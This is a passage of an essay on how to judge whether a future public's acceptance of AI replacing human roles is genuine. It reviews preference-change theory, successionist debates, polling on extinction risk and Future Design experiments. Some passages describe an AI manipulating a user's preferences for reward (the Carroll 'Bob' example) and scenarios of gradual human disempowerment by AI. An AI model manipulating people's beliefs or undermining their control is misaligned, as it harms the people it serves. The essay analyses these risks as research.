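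Asking people both before and after a change can also fail, as Pettigrew shows. A would-be parent values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. After adopting, the person values parenthood at 12 and a child-free life at 8. They prefer parenthood at both times, but they now have a life they value at 12 when they could have kept one they valued at 120. A society that replaced its human judges could make the same mistake. By 2080, going back might be a terrible idea because nobody would know how to do the job, and people could truthfully say so while being much less satisfied with their lives than their grandparents were. A survey that asked only whether they wanted to go back would miss that drop in satisfaction.

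Three people in 2080 might all tell a pollster that they accept AI courts, but for different reasons. The first has compared the records of AI and human courts, listened to the critics and decided that the AI judges are fairer. Her acceptance is reflective endorsement. The second has never thought about it because human judges aren't available, but he would take his case to one if a human court reopened nearby. He has adapted to having no alternative. The third learned about the courts from lessons and AI assistants supplied by the company that runs them, and the company deliberately left out the courts' failures. Her acceptance is the result of manipulation, and she would be angry to find out. To tell the three apart, the pollster would have to find out what would change their minds.

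Growing up with something can't be enough to discredit a person's view of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. People who object to AI courts because they value freedom also got that value from their upbringing.

An AI system that serves people's preferences and can also change them faces the same difficulty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the system scores −100 for showing him one. But that turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later one scores +100. The total over three rounds is +100, so a system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judged by his preferences at each moment, will convert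 him. A system that instead serves the preferences Bob starts with works well unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist, in which case it keeps him one for good.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI should serve. All of them either encourage influence that people wouldn't want or make the system so cautious that it often does nothing. They also find that changing the story while keeping the numbers exactly the same can make the influence seem welcome. For example, few people would object if the system had talked someone out of an unhealthy habit. So we can't tell whether a change was legitimate just from a record of what people wanted at each date. We also need to know what changed their minds and whether the new view is any good.

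### How opinion could change without a plan

The institutions that the public of 2080 is supposed to judge might have formed its opinions. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains how this could happen even if nobody intended it. The paper treats culture as ideas, habits and stories that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as recipes and ways of settling disputes do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. So far, all of them have needed human carriers, so an ideology that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared with them. This put a rough limit on how harmful ideas could become. Once AI systems create ideas, choose among them and pass them on to each other, an idea could keep spreading however badly its human followers fared.

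Money would push in the same direction. A company that replaces its staff with AI can spend some of the savings on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Friendlier laws and attitudes then make the next round of automation easier. People are also less able to resist, because they can no longer strike and have less to spend.

Fixing one problem can create another. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, they depend on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes. If it regulates AI-made media to protect them, it gains power over what they hear, including about the state.

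David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that people may come to see a human surgeon as we would see a child performing an operation. The resources that keep one "legacy human" alive might run millions of virtual beings who seem kinder and more deserving, so keeping the human alive could start to look wasteful. Laws that favour humans could look "speciesist", and arguing for them might even become illegal in practice. Someone who grew up with these opinions would be able to give a sensible defence of them.

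AI could also help people resist. Duvenaud's main hope is that everyone will have an AI adviser that is really on their side and warns them about what is happening. But he worries that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to stop it, as with the First World War, and that governments may not let citizens use AI that is good at organising opposition to them. He and his co-authors don't claim to know which force will win.

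*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and doesn't measure how far opinion has already moved. States and companies have long used schools, newspapers and television to improve their reputations, and publics have turned against them anyway. But those publics could withhold their labour and taxes, and humans made most of what they read. The paper suggests tracking the share of widely consumed content that humans create. If that share were tiny by 2080, we would learn much less from a poll showing contentment with AI courts than we would from the same poll today.

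### Successionists and their critics

Some people wouldn't mind if there were no human public left in 2080. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a September 2025 symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that if AI could take it much further than we can, and have better experiences than we can imagine, perhaps we should let it.

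Vox's reporter replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to speak for the universe, but it works less well against Faggella, since a conscious AI would also be someone, and its life would be valuable to it.

A better reply is that Faggella's argument gives us a reason to create such minds but no reason to disappear, since both could exist. He would need to add that there isn't room for both, or that the successors would make better use of the resources humans consume, and it is much harder to ask people to die for that. He would also need to be right that the successors were conscious. If they weren't, the consciousness he wants to pass on would be lost, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

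In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that even without AI, our descendants will eventually have very different values, beliefs and ways of thinking. He expects them to become more capable than earlier generations, take over their positions of power and possibly rebel against them. He asks why we should worry so much more about AI descendants if we can accept this from human ones. Early AIs would be built to fit into human roles, so he expects them to start with many of our values and then change along with us. He attributes the extra worry to partiality, an instinct to favour our own side that we over-apply because AI seems so different from us. He thinks it is too early for strong regulation, but supports cheap precautions such as insurance against robots taking most jobs.

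Hanson is right that later people's values will differ from ours anyway, and that difference alone isn't a reason to ignore them. One reader replied that AIs may have no values at all. If automated factories kept building self-driving cars after everyone had died, the result wouldn't be a society with unfamiliar values, because nobody would be left. This reply depends on what future AIs are like.

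*Gradual Disempowerment* offers a stronger objection, which applies even if AIs have values. When human values drifted in the past, they had to stay compatible with keeping humans alive, because only humans could carry them, but the values of AI descendants wouldn't have this constraint. Hanson trusts law and competition more than goodwill to keep the peace. But according to the paper, law and competition have served people partly because states and companies needed people. Someone could accept this objection without being partial to humans.

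Other people reject replacement outright. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool that lets humans flourish. This position doesn't require believing that humans are worth more than any possible AI. Parents can refuse to exchange their child for a more talented one without claiming that theirs is the best, and humans could refuse to be replaced on similar grounds.

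It is unclear exactly what this position protects. Vox's reporter, who opposes the successionists, concedes that "human" has never been a fixed category and that even farming changed the shape of our jaws. If people in 2300 freely chose to alter themselves until we would hardly recognise them, a ban made in 2026 would impose our tastes on them. People have also used the instinct to favour their own kind to justify some terrible things, so having the instinct isn't the same as endorsing it. The case for refusing replacement is most convincing when it concerns people who exist and don't want to be replaced. It is weaker for people further in the future, because the refusal could overrule those who might want something else.

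### Four tests of reflective endorsement

None of the three positions settles whether a particular public has thought its view through. Researchers can test that without deciding who is right, as long as they test people who reject displacement and people who accept it in the same way.

A considered view should survive the strongest opposing argument, preferably made by someone who believes it. People who reject replacement would hear Faggella's case or Hanson's, and people who accept it would hear the replies. Researchers could then ask participants to restate the opposing case in a way its supporters would recognise, to check whether they had understood it. Skilled persuaders can talk people out of sound views, though, so both sides need speakers of similar ability.

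The view should also stay the same when the question is worded differently. Researchers can ask a random half of the participants about AI "replacing" humans and the other half about AI "succeeding" them, both before and after they deliberate. If deliberation helps people work out what they think, the gap between the two groups' answers should shrink. Thorough propaganda could also shrink it, since people who have fully absorbed a doctrine will repeat it however the question is worded.

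People should therefore learn how they may have come to hold their view, and then say whether they still hold it. In 2080, this would mean telling people who paid for their lessons and what their AI assistants left out. People who object to AI today could hear Hanson's theory that their objection comes from an over-applied instinct. But the reluctant father in Pettigrew's example passed a similar test, because the method had already changed what he valued.

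Researchers should also ask people beforehand which methods of changing minds they would accept. The public of 2026 can't know what its grandchildren will conclude about AI courts, but it can say that it would respect a conclusion they reached in schools that taught both sides, and wouldn't respect one they reached through AI assistants designed to hide the courts' mistakes. People may find it easier to agree on methods than on outcomes, and a later public could check whether people had kept to the agreement.

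Finally, the view should last. Researchers can ask the same people again after several months and compare them with a control group. Asking again can reveal enthusiasm that fades, as the wish for thirty minutes of social media does. It won't reveal adaptation, which may get stronger with time, so researchers should also ask people how well they think their lives are going and what they would choose if the old arrangement were available again.

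A delay is useful only if people can still act on second thoughts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to change those goals later. A public that had automated its courts but kept some human judges working could survey people every few years on whether they still accepted the change, and reverse it if they didn't. A public that had also closed its law schools could still run the survey, but it would have trouble acting on the result. All four tests would have to come before any displacement from existence.

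## What surveys find before any deliberation

Few people have had to decide how bad human extinction would be, so surveys on the question mostly collect first reactions, which deliberation would have to improve on. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) measured these reactions with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. Those who did then judged which difference in badness was greater, the one between nobody dying and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying.

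With 8 billion people alive, the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people is 6.4 billion deaths. The difference between that catastrophe and extinction is another 1.6 billion. Anyone who mainly counts deaths will say the first difference is greater. Anyone who mainly cares about the long-term future will say the second is, because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing all of them. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

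They gave each of 1,251 British participants one of five versions of the question, chosen at random, and repeated the study with 855 Americans.

| Version | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
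| Humanity reaches a utopia if it survives | 77% | 67% |

The zebra version suggests that sympathy for the victims affects people's answers, with human deaths drawing more attention away from the species than zebra deaths do. A version in which people were made sterile instead of killed had a similar effect in Britain, but in the American sample its difference from the plain version could have been due to chance.

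Losing a wonderful future is worse than losing a mediocre one, so someone with a settled view could answer the utopia version differently. That result therefore doesn't show that people's views are unformed. The effect of the reminder is better evidence that they are. People who received it read that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and would have none if nobody did. Any adult could have worked that out, yet the share who found extinction uniquely bad doubled. Schubert and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the 27-point gap means that at least roughly a quarter of people would have answered differently if they had received the other version.

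Some of this gap may arise because people who read the plain version assumed that a civilisation that lost 80% of its members would never recover, in which case killing the rest would add less to the loss. The reminder said that recovery was possible, but it also told readers, in bold type, what to think about, and no version drew the same attention to what the victims would go through. Schubert and colleagues warn that answers to the plain version may not reflect careful thought, but the same may be true of answers given after the reminder.

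These percentages also leave out participants who ranked the outcomes in a different order: 17% of the British participants who read the plain version and 22% of those who read the reminder. If we count them as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures for the plain, reminder and utopia versions fall to 19%, 39% and 67%. Some may have misread the question. Others may have thought extinction would be better than surviving a disaster, or even than humanity carrying on. Their answers would be worth following up in a study of how people feel about being replaced.

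It is unclear whether careful thought would lead people to find extinction uniquely bad. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find it uniquely bad. So were people whose most important cause was preventing such catastrophes, 24 of 28 of whom held this view in the plain version. But the second group may have chosen the cause because they already held the view, and people who do well on the test may differ from others in many ways.

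### Why reasons barely move priorities

People who think extinction would be terrible may still not want governments to make preventing it their top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. For preventing extinction to become society's very highest priority, the median American participant thought the chance would have to be 30%, and the median Chinese participant thought it would have to be 40%.

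These thresholds are high. With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing people's minds. In the first experiment, half of the participants began by saying how likely a risk to a city of one million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This was meant to help them see how much more was at stake with extinction, and so set a lower threshold for it. Their median threshold for extinction was indeed lower, at 9.5% compared with 20% for the other participants. But the two groups differed little when they then chose between spending on extinction risks and spending on other issues, such as healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour extinction risks), the group that had considered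 the city averaged 0.64 and the other group 0.54, a difference that could easily be chance.

In the second experiment, people took a 10- to 15-minute lesson on expected value, which means multiplying the chance of an event by how much it matters. Most of them understood it, since 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. But their threshold stayed at about 20%, and their priorities were almost identical to those of people who had no lesson. The lesson did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so more of them thought extinction too unlikely to be the top priority.

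The two papers measure different judgments, which may explain why a short reminder could double the share of people giving one answer while a whole lesson couldn't move another. Schubert and colleagues asked which of two losses would be greater if it happened, while Coleman and colleagues asked how to use limited resources against a loss that might never happen. Someone could consistently think that extinction would be by far the worst outcome and still put healthcare first, because she thinks extinction is unlikely or doubts that spending would prevent it. In one of the American samples, 92% thought that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but a slight reduction might not seem worth the money.

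The two teams also intervened in different ways. One reminded people of a part of the loss they had overlooked, while the other taught them a method and let them apply it to a subject they had never used it on. Nobody seems to have combined the two by reminding people of the long term and then asking about their priorities.

Coleman and colleagues conclude that people's priorities are relatively fixed, but their own results give some reason for doubt. In their first American study, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. That is easier to agree with when no other issues are listed. When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In the first study, 71% also said the risk would have to be higher than their own estimate of it before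 reducing it should be the top priority. So at least 34% of participants agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the top priority and also implied that the risk was too low for that.

The groups that received no treatment in the two experiments also gave very different answers on the same scale. Their average was 0.54 in January 2023, leaning towards extinction risks, and −0.68 in March, leaning towards other issues. That gap is about twelve times the difference that thinking about the city made. Just before answering, the January group had imagined a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it struck, while the March group had estimated how likely extinction was. Coleman and colleagues didn't set out to compare these two groups, so something else may explain the gap. But people's priorities could change little in response to arguments and still depend heavily on what the survey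 had them think about a minute earlier.

Voters who worry about AI mostly don't treat it as a priority either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the voters surveyed thought extinction was likely and didn't name AI, so over nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked other issues higher. They may think politicians can't do anything about it. They may also have ticked "likely" without believing it the way they believe their rent will go up.

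### Support for bans

People sound much firmer when surveys ask about banning AI. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, began the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey series in 2021. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences, rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. In a second AIMS survey in 2023, 69% supported that ban and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The institute ran another wave in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no results from it.

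The rise of eight points over three years is smaller than the effect of choosing a different sample. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 1,510 people through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and only 57% supported the ban. The Prolific sample was more liberal and knew more about AI, but differences like these didn't reliably explain the gap. Schubert and colleagues also recruited their British participants on Prolific, and Coleman and colleagues recruited all their American participants there. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are probably still fairly reliable, but the American public's median estimate of extinction risk may not be 5%.

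It is also hard to know what people mean when they support a ban. In 2023, 71% of AIMS respondents supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the survey worded the question as opposition. These figures add up to 108%, so some people must agree with whichever statement they read. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against unregulated AI, found that 64% of American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The same person could support a ban, a wait for proof of safety and a slowdown if she understands "ban" to mean a temporary ban rather than a permanent one.

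Moral objections to AI as such are less common. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. Just over a quarter agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, about half disagreed, and the rest chose the middle option. Even more people, 37%, chose the middle option when asked whether creating AI is a matter of right and wrong at all. A yes-or-no poll would force these people to pick a side. In the same survey, 59% agreed that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should never be crossed", and 66% agreed that it will "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits". At least a quarter must have agreed with both, which is consistent because the statements could describe the same event, first with disapproval and then with admiration.

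### How opinion has drifted since 2021

Surveys that repeat the same question show how much the public's answers change without organised deliberation. Our World in Data notes that such data on AI is rare. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) contains one of the longest series, which tracks the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

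| Year | All adults | Ages 18 to 29 | Ages 50 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the 2021 question described AI a little differently, so the comparison is cleaner from 2022. Almost all of the change happened between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months in which people could use ChatGPT. Researchers who ran a deliberation that December and surveyed the participants again the next summer might have found concern 14 points higher. Without a control group, they could have attributed the increase to the deliberation.

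The total hardly changed after 2023 because shifts in different age groups cancelled out. The youngest group became 13 points more concerned, while people aged 50 to 64 became 12 points less concerned. Only about a quarter of those under 30 in 2023 had turned 30 by 2026, so people moving between age groups can't explain much of this. Stable totals can therefore hide real changes of opinion, as well as the random switching that Jenke and King found.

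The pattern also depends on the question. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. A politician who read Gallup's 2025 results would have thought the public was warming to AI, while one who read Pew's would have seen almost no change.

Concern about extinction has also fallen and risen. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. This fell to 43% in YouGov's November survey and, as MarketingProfs reported, to 36% in late 2024, before rising again in 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while concern among conservatives stayed at about 45%.

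People may have had good reasons to change their minds. AI improved enormously over these years, and a public that learned from events would probably change its level of concern. But AI was also improving in 2024, when concern about extinction fell, perhaps because people had got used to chatbots or heard less about the danger. New evidence also seems unlikely to explain the whole change, because liberals responded to it so much more than conservatives.

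Results from differently worded questions in 2026 differ by more than most of these changes over time. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% of Americans concerned about a threat to human survival, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes another September poll. Jain's figure for people who thought extinction likely was 27%. All three could be accurate, because people can worry about something they don't expect to happen. Specialists' answers also vary with wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, included three similar questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the share who put the chance above 10% ranged from 41% to 51% depending on the question.

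The trend on work is more consistent. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found a rise from 73% to 79% in a single year. Workers are much less worried about their own jobs. A Quinnipiac University poll (2026) found that 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% in 2025. These polls measure predictions and worries, not whether people would accept losing their jobs to AI in exchange for, say, a good income.

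### The missing question about replacement

No one seems to have surveyed a representative sample on whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, or varied how soon or how gradually this would happen. This is a serious gap because, as Chin and colleagues point out, the idea that AI should succeed us is gaining momentum.

The closest attempt, *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), is nearly a decade old. It asked readers who should be in control if superintelligence arrives and which of twelve futures they preferred. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the options. In one, an AI runs society under strict rules and most people think this is a good thing. In another, AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, so that people see the AIs as worthy descendants. The survey had 14,866 responses, but they came from people who chose to take a survey accompanying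 a book about AI, and such people can be very unlike the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that attendees at a Harvard event on the topic put the risk at about 50% before it began, against a median of 5% among AI researchers.

Other surveys ask about parts of the question. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asks whether AI systems will be as good as human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years, and whether they will put human experts out of a job. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked how AI will change human capacities by 2035, and 25% of Americans thought it would change people mostly for the worse, while 9% thought mostly for the better. Both ask people what they think will happen, not whether they would accept it. A survey quoted by Election Law Blog asked about displacing humans from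 control, and found that 75% of people in China supported replacing members of parliament with AI, while 60% of Americans opposed it. These answers may reflect people's views of their politicians more than their views of AI.

The closest evidence on speed comes from Coleman and colleagues, who asked Americans how bad extinction would be if it were immediate or gradual, and painful or painless. People thought painful extinction was worse but, on average, considered even painless extinction bad. The article reports the comparison of immediate and gradual extinction only in a supplement, and neither version mentioned AI successors. In their three surveys on the subject, between 7% and 9% of people said that extinction within a century would be good, and another fifth to a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad. Some of them might welcome successors, and others might think the planet would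 be better off without us. *The End of the World*, a project by the Oregon Research Institute, is now studying the public's responses to extinction, including whether some people are indifferent to it or favour it.

The utopia version of Schubert and colleagues' study made extinction seem worse because humanity would lose a wonderful future. A successionist would reply that AI could have that future instead. Researchers could test whether people accept this reply by adding a version in which humans die out and AI successors go on to live extremely good lives. If far fewer people found extinction uniquely bad in this version than in the utopia version, that would suggest they mainly want the future to go well, whoever lives in it. If the share stayed about the same, they probably want humans to be there.

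One result suggests that many people care about humanity continuing for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to choose between a million humans at a time for 300,000 years and a billion at a time for 300 years. People preferred the longer history, even though both options had the same amount of human life and the same happiness. This is hard to explain if they only want as much good life as possible. But people might count AI descendants as a continuation of humanity, particularly if AIs replaced humans over centuries and nobody died early because of it. The sterility version is the nearest existing test of such a replacement, but it changed answers clearly in Britain and not in America, so it gives little idea of what either public would say.

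## Laboratory experiments with imaginary future people

Coleman and colleagues taught people a way of weighing the future, but participants' priorities barely changed. Future Design instead asks people to speak for later generations. To test whether this changes decisions, most researchers have used one simple game in which helping later people means giving something up now.

### How the game works

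Three people form a "generation" and have ten minutes to choose between option A, which pays their group 3,600 yen (roughly $36), and option B, which pays 2,700. They also decide how to divide the money. Then three new people take their place. If the first group chose B, the second group faces the same choice. If the first group chose A, both of the second group's options fall by 900 yen, to 2,700 and 1,800. Each further choice of A takes another 900 yen from every group that follows, and no later group can reverse the loss.

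| Generation | Payment if every group picks A | Payment if every group picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 0 | 2,700 |
| Total | 9,000 | 13,500 |

A group that picks A gains 900 yen, or 300 per person, but every later group loses 900. If every group picks A, the fifth can choose only between earning nothing and losing 900 yen. Later groups cannot reward or punish earlier ones, so people who care only about their own pay will always pick A.

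### One person speaks for the future

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) introduced the game in *Negotiating with the future*, recruiting 210 students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan. In 12 chains of five groups, 180 students made decisions, and the rest only received what earlier groups left them. Five chains played the plain game. In the other seven, one member of each group was assigned to negotiate for later groups but was still paid from their own group's money. The instructions didn't mention generations or sustainability.

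In the plain game, 7 of 25 groups chose B (28%). When groups included a representative for later groups, 21 of 35 chose B (60%). Of the other members of these groups, 54% ended up favouring B, compared with 28% of people in the plain game, so the representatives weren't simply outvoting them. Of the 33 representatives whose final opinion is known, 10 favoured A despite their role.

The groups in a chain weren't independent, because each could see on a whiteboard what the earlier ones had chosen, so it is safer to treat each chain as one observation. Chains without a representative chose B an average of 1.4 times out of five, compared with 3 times for chains with one. If the role made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 5% of the time, so the evidence is decent but far from overwhelming.

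Two later experiments in South Asia used the same role. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2016), in *Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society*, ran the game with 504 people in Bangladesh, half in the capital, Dhaka, and half in farming villages in Bogra district. Timilsina, Kotani and colleagues (2019), in *Accountability as a resolution for intergenerational sustainability dilemma*, ran it in four Nepalese cities.

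| Place | Groups choosing B in the plain game | Groups choosing B with one representative |
|---|---|---|
| Kochi, students | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Dhaka | 13 of 42 (31%) | 12 of 42 (29%) |
| Bogra villages | 31 of 42 (74%) | 36 of 42 (86%) |
| Nepalese cities | 38 of 59 (64%) | 33 of 47 (70%) |

Outside Japan, the effect mostly disappears. Across the three South Asian sites, 57% of groups chose B without a representative and 62% with one, and the difference at each site could be due to chance. Where people lived mattered far more than whether their group had a representative. Shahrier and colleagues attribute the gap between Dhaka and the villages to "capitalism", meaning the modernisation of competitive societies, but a capital city and a farming district also differ in many other ways.

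In Japan, the role has worked in more than one experiment. Hiromitsu asked 447 members of the public, in groups of three, whether the government should put off the cost of its finances for 30 years or share it between present and future people. According to Saijo, 60 of 83 ordinary groups (72%) chose to share the cost, compared with 57 of 65 groups (88%) that included an imaginary future person. The answers did not affect anyone's taxes, so participants could choose to share the cost without paying any of it.

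Differences in how prosocial the players were may explain part of the difference between countries. In a separate test, researchers classed people as prosocial if they tended to share fairly with a stranger. In Kochi, the only groups that chose B without a representative were those with three prosocial members (7 of 16 did). Adding a representative made little difference to such groups but raised mixed groups to a similar level, with 13 of 21 choosing B. The role seems to have made up for a lack of concern in the mixed Kochi groups, but it didn't do so in Dhaka, where groups with no prosocial members rarely chose B either without a representative (3 of 26) or with one (1 of 27). Every Kochi group with a representative had at least one prosocial member, so perhaps a representative is effective only when someone in the group is willing to listen.

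### Everyone takes the role

If one representative of future people can't persuade the other two members of a group in Dhaka, all three could take the role. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017), in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential solution*, call this "future ahead and back". The members first imagine that they are the next group and say what they want the group before them to choose. They then make the decision as themselves. If it differs from their earlier request, they choose between the two by majority vote.

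With this procedure, 41 of 48 groups in Dhaka (85%) chose B, compared with 31% in the plain game. The comparison groups appear to be from the earlier experiment, since the counts match exactly. In a talk with the same title, Shahrier (2020) reports that 62% of the comparison groups had no prosocial member, compared with 31% of the new groups. This difference can't explain the result, because among groups without a prosocial member, 12 of 15 chose B after taking the future role, and 3 of 26 did in the plain game.

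About half of the 144 participants said in interviews that they had moved from A to B, and nobody had moved the other way. Those who switched included 18 of the 33 people classed as competitive, who in the separate test had tended to choose whatever put them furthest ahead of a stranger. These people may have switched because they felt awkward refusing a request they had just made themselves, as a few minutes of role-play is unlikely to have made them care about strangers.

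### Having to explain

The Nepalese experiment also tested a version in which nobody took the future role. Each group had to write down the reasons for its choice and advice, which the organisers passed on to later groups. Of 48 groups, 41 chose B (again 85%), compared with 64% in the plain game.

*Future Forebearers* (Saijo, 2021) gives both 85% figures without the shares from the plain games, which makes the two methods look equally effective. Taking the future role added 54 points in Dhaka, while having to explain added 21 in Nepal. But the Nepalese groups started so high that they could have gained at most 36 points, so we can't tell from these figures which method is stronger. Finding out would require running both in the same place.

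The Nepalese result also mixes two effects, since most groups both wrote advice and read the advice of earlier groups. Only the first group in each chain had no advice to read, and about eight such groups are too few to separate the effects. Timilsina, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Does Being Intergenerationally Accountable Resolve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, find that having to explain a choice helped less as more of the earlier groups chose B. Having to give reasons also does little to restrain people who are comfortable giving selfish ones. One group wrote that its predecessors had kindly chosen B, so it could choose A without doing much harm. Another group that chose A advised its successors to "play for your benefit".

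In interviews afterwards, 72% of the participants who had to explain themselves said that they had favoured B both before and after the discussion, compared with 56% in the plain game. If they remembered correctly, much of the effect came before the discussion, from knowing that they would have to explain themselves. But people who have just chosen the generous option may like to think that they favoured it all along.

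### Advice to the past

The game makes it obvious which choice is better for later people, but with real policies this is often unclear. Nakagawa, Kotani and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational retrospective viewpoints and individual preferences of policies for future*, tested role-taking on a question without an obvious answer: what to do with the forests that cover 84% of Kochi Prefecture. They briefed 155 residents on the forests' history and problems and presented five options. The prefecture could carry on as before, abandon its inefficient forests, give them minimal care, build roads that would keep forestry going, or turn the land into recreation forests.

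Some participants considered the question as people of the present. Their favourite option changed from recreation forests to minimal care after they discussed the question in groups of four. The others first read newspapers from 30 years earlier and wrote advice to the people of that time, which showed them what it is like to wish that earlier people had acted differently. They then imagined themselves 30 years in the future and discussed what they would want people in the present to choose. Their favourite was forest roads both after writing the advice and after the discussion.

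Writing to the past seems to have shifted opinion before anyone played a future person or argued with a neighbour. Nakagawa and colleagues can show that the exercise changed which policy people thought best. It is harder to say whether opinion improved, because there is no payoff table for comparing the policies. People in 2047 might be grateful for forest roads, or they might wish that somebody had left the trees alone.

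Looking back may not affect everyone. Saijo describes a similar exercise with 379 Kochi residents on national and local finances. Taking the future role made people more likely to support a plan to make regions more self-reliant, but only if they scored above the median on either critical thinking or "generativity", a measure of how actively someone tries to create things of value for the next generation. Dividing participants into groups after the fact can produce patterns like this by chance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

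### Why the role works, when it does

The simplest explanation is that participants do what they think the researchers want. Telling someone to speak for later groups is a strong hint, and a student in a room run by professors may take it. Kamijo and colleagues admit that they may have overestimated the effect for this reason, and suggest repeating the experiment in countries with weaker hierarchies, such as Australia. The future-ahead-and-back procedure gives an even stronger hint. Anyone who imagines being the next group will ask for B, since B costs the next group nothing, and would have to contradict that request in front of the experimenter to choose A a few minutes later.

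Obedience can't fully explain the Kochi result, since representatives in Dhaka received much the same instruction and it made no difference there. No one told the other two members of the Kochi groups to care about the future, yet twice as many of them favoured B as in the plain game. They may have seen the choice from the next group's side, or they may just have found it embarrassing to argue for taking money from people whose spokesman was sitting opposite. Participants could also see the next group in the waiting room.

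The effect can also occur without pressure from other group members. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, used a one-player version of the game, in which participants said what they would do in 36 situations. People were more likely to choose the sustainable option if they first took the next player's position. This supports perspective-taking as an explanation, although a lone player can still want to please the researcher or avoid contradicting themselves.

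A better comparison would give one member of each group an unrelated cause to argue for, such as a donation to the university. If these groups also gave up money, the effect would come mainly from having an advocate for any cause. Researchers could also have participants make the request as future people on one day, then make the real decision in private a week later. A real change of viewpoint should last longer than a reluctance to contradict oneself.

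### More generous, but more consistent?

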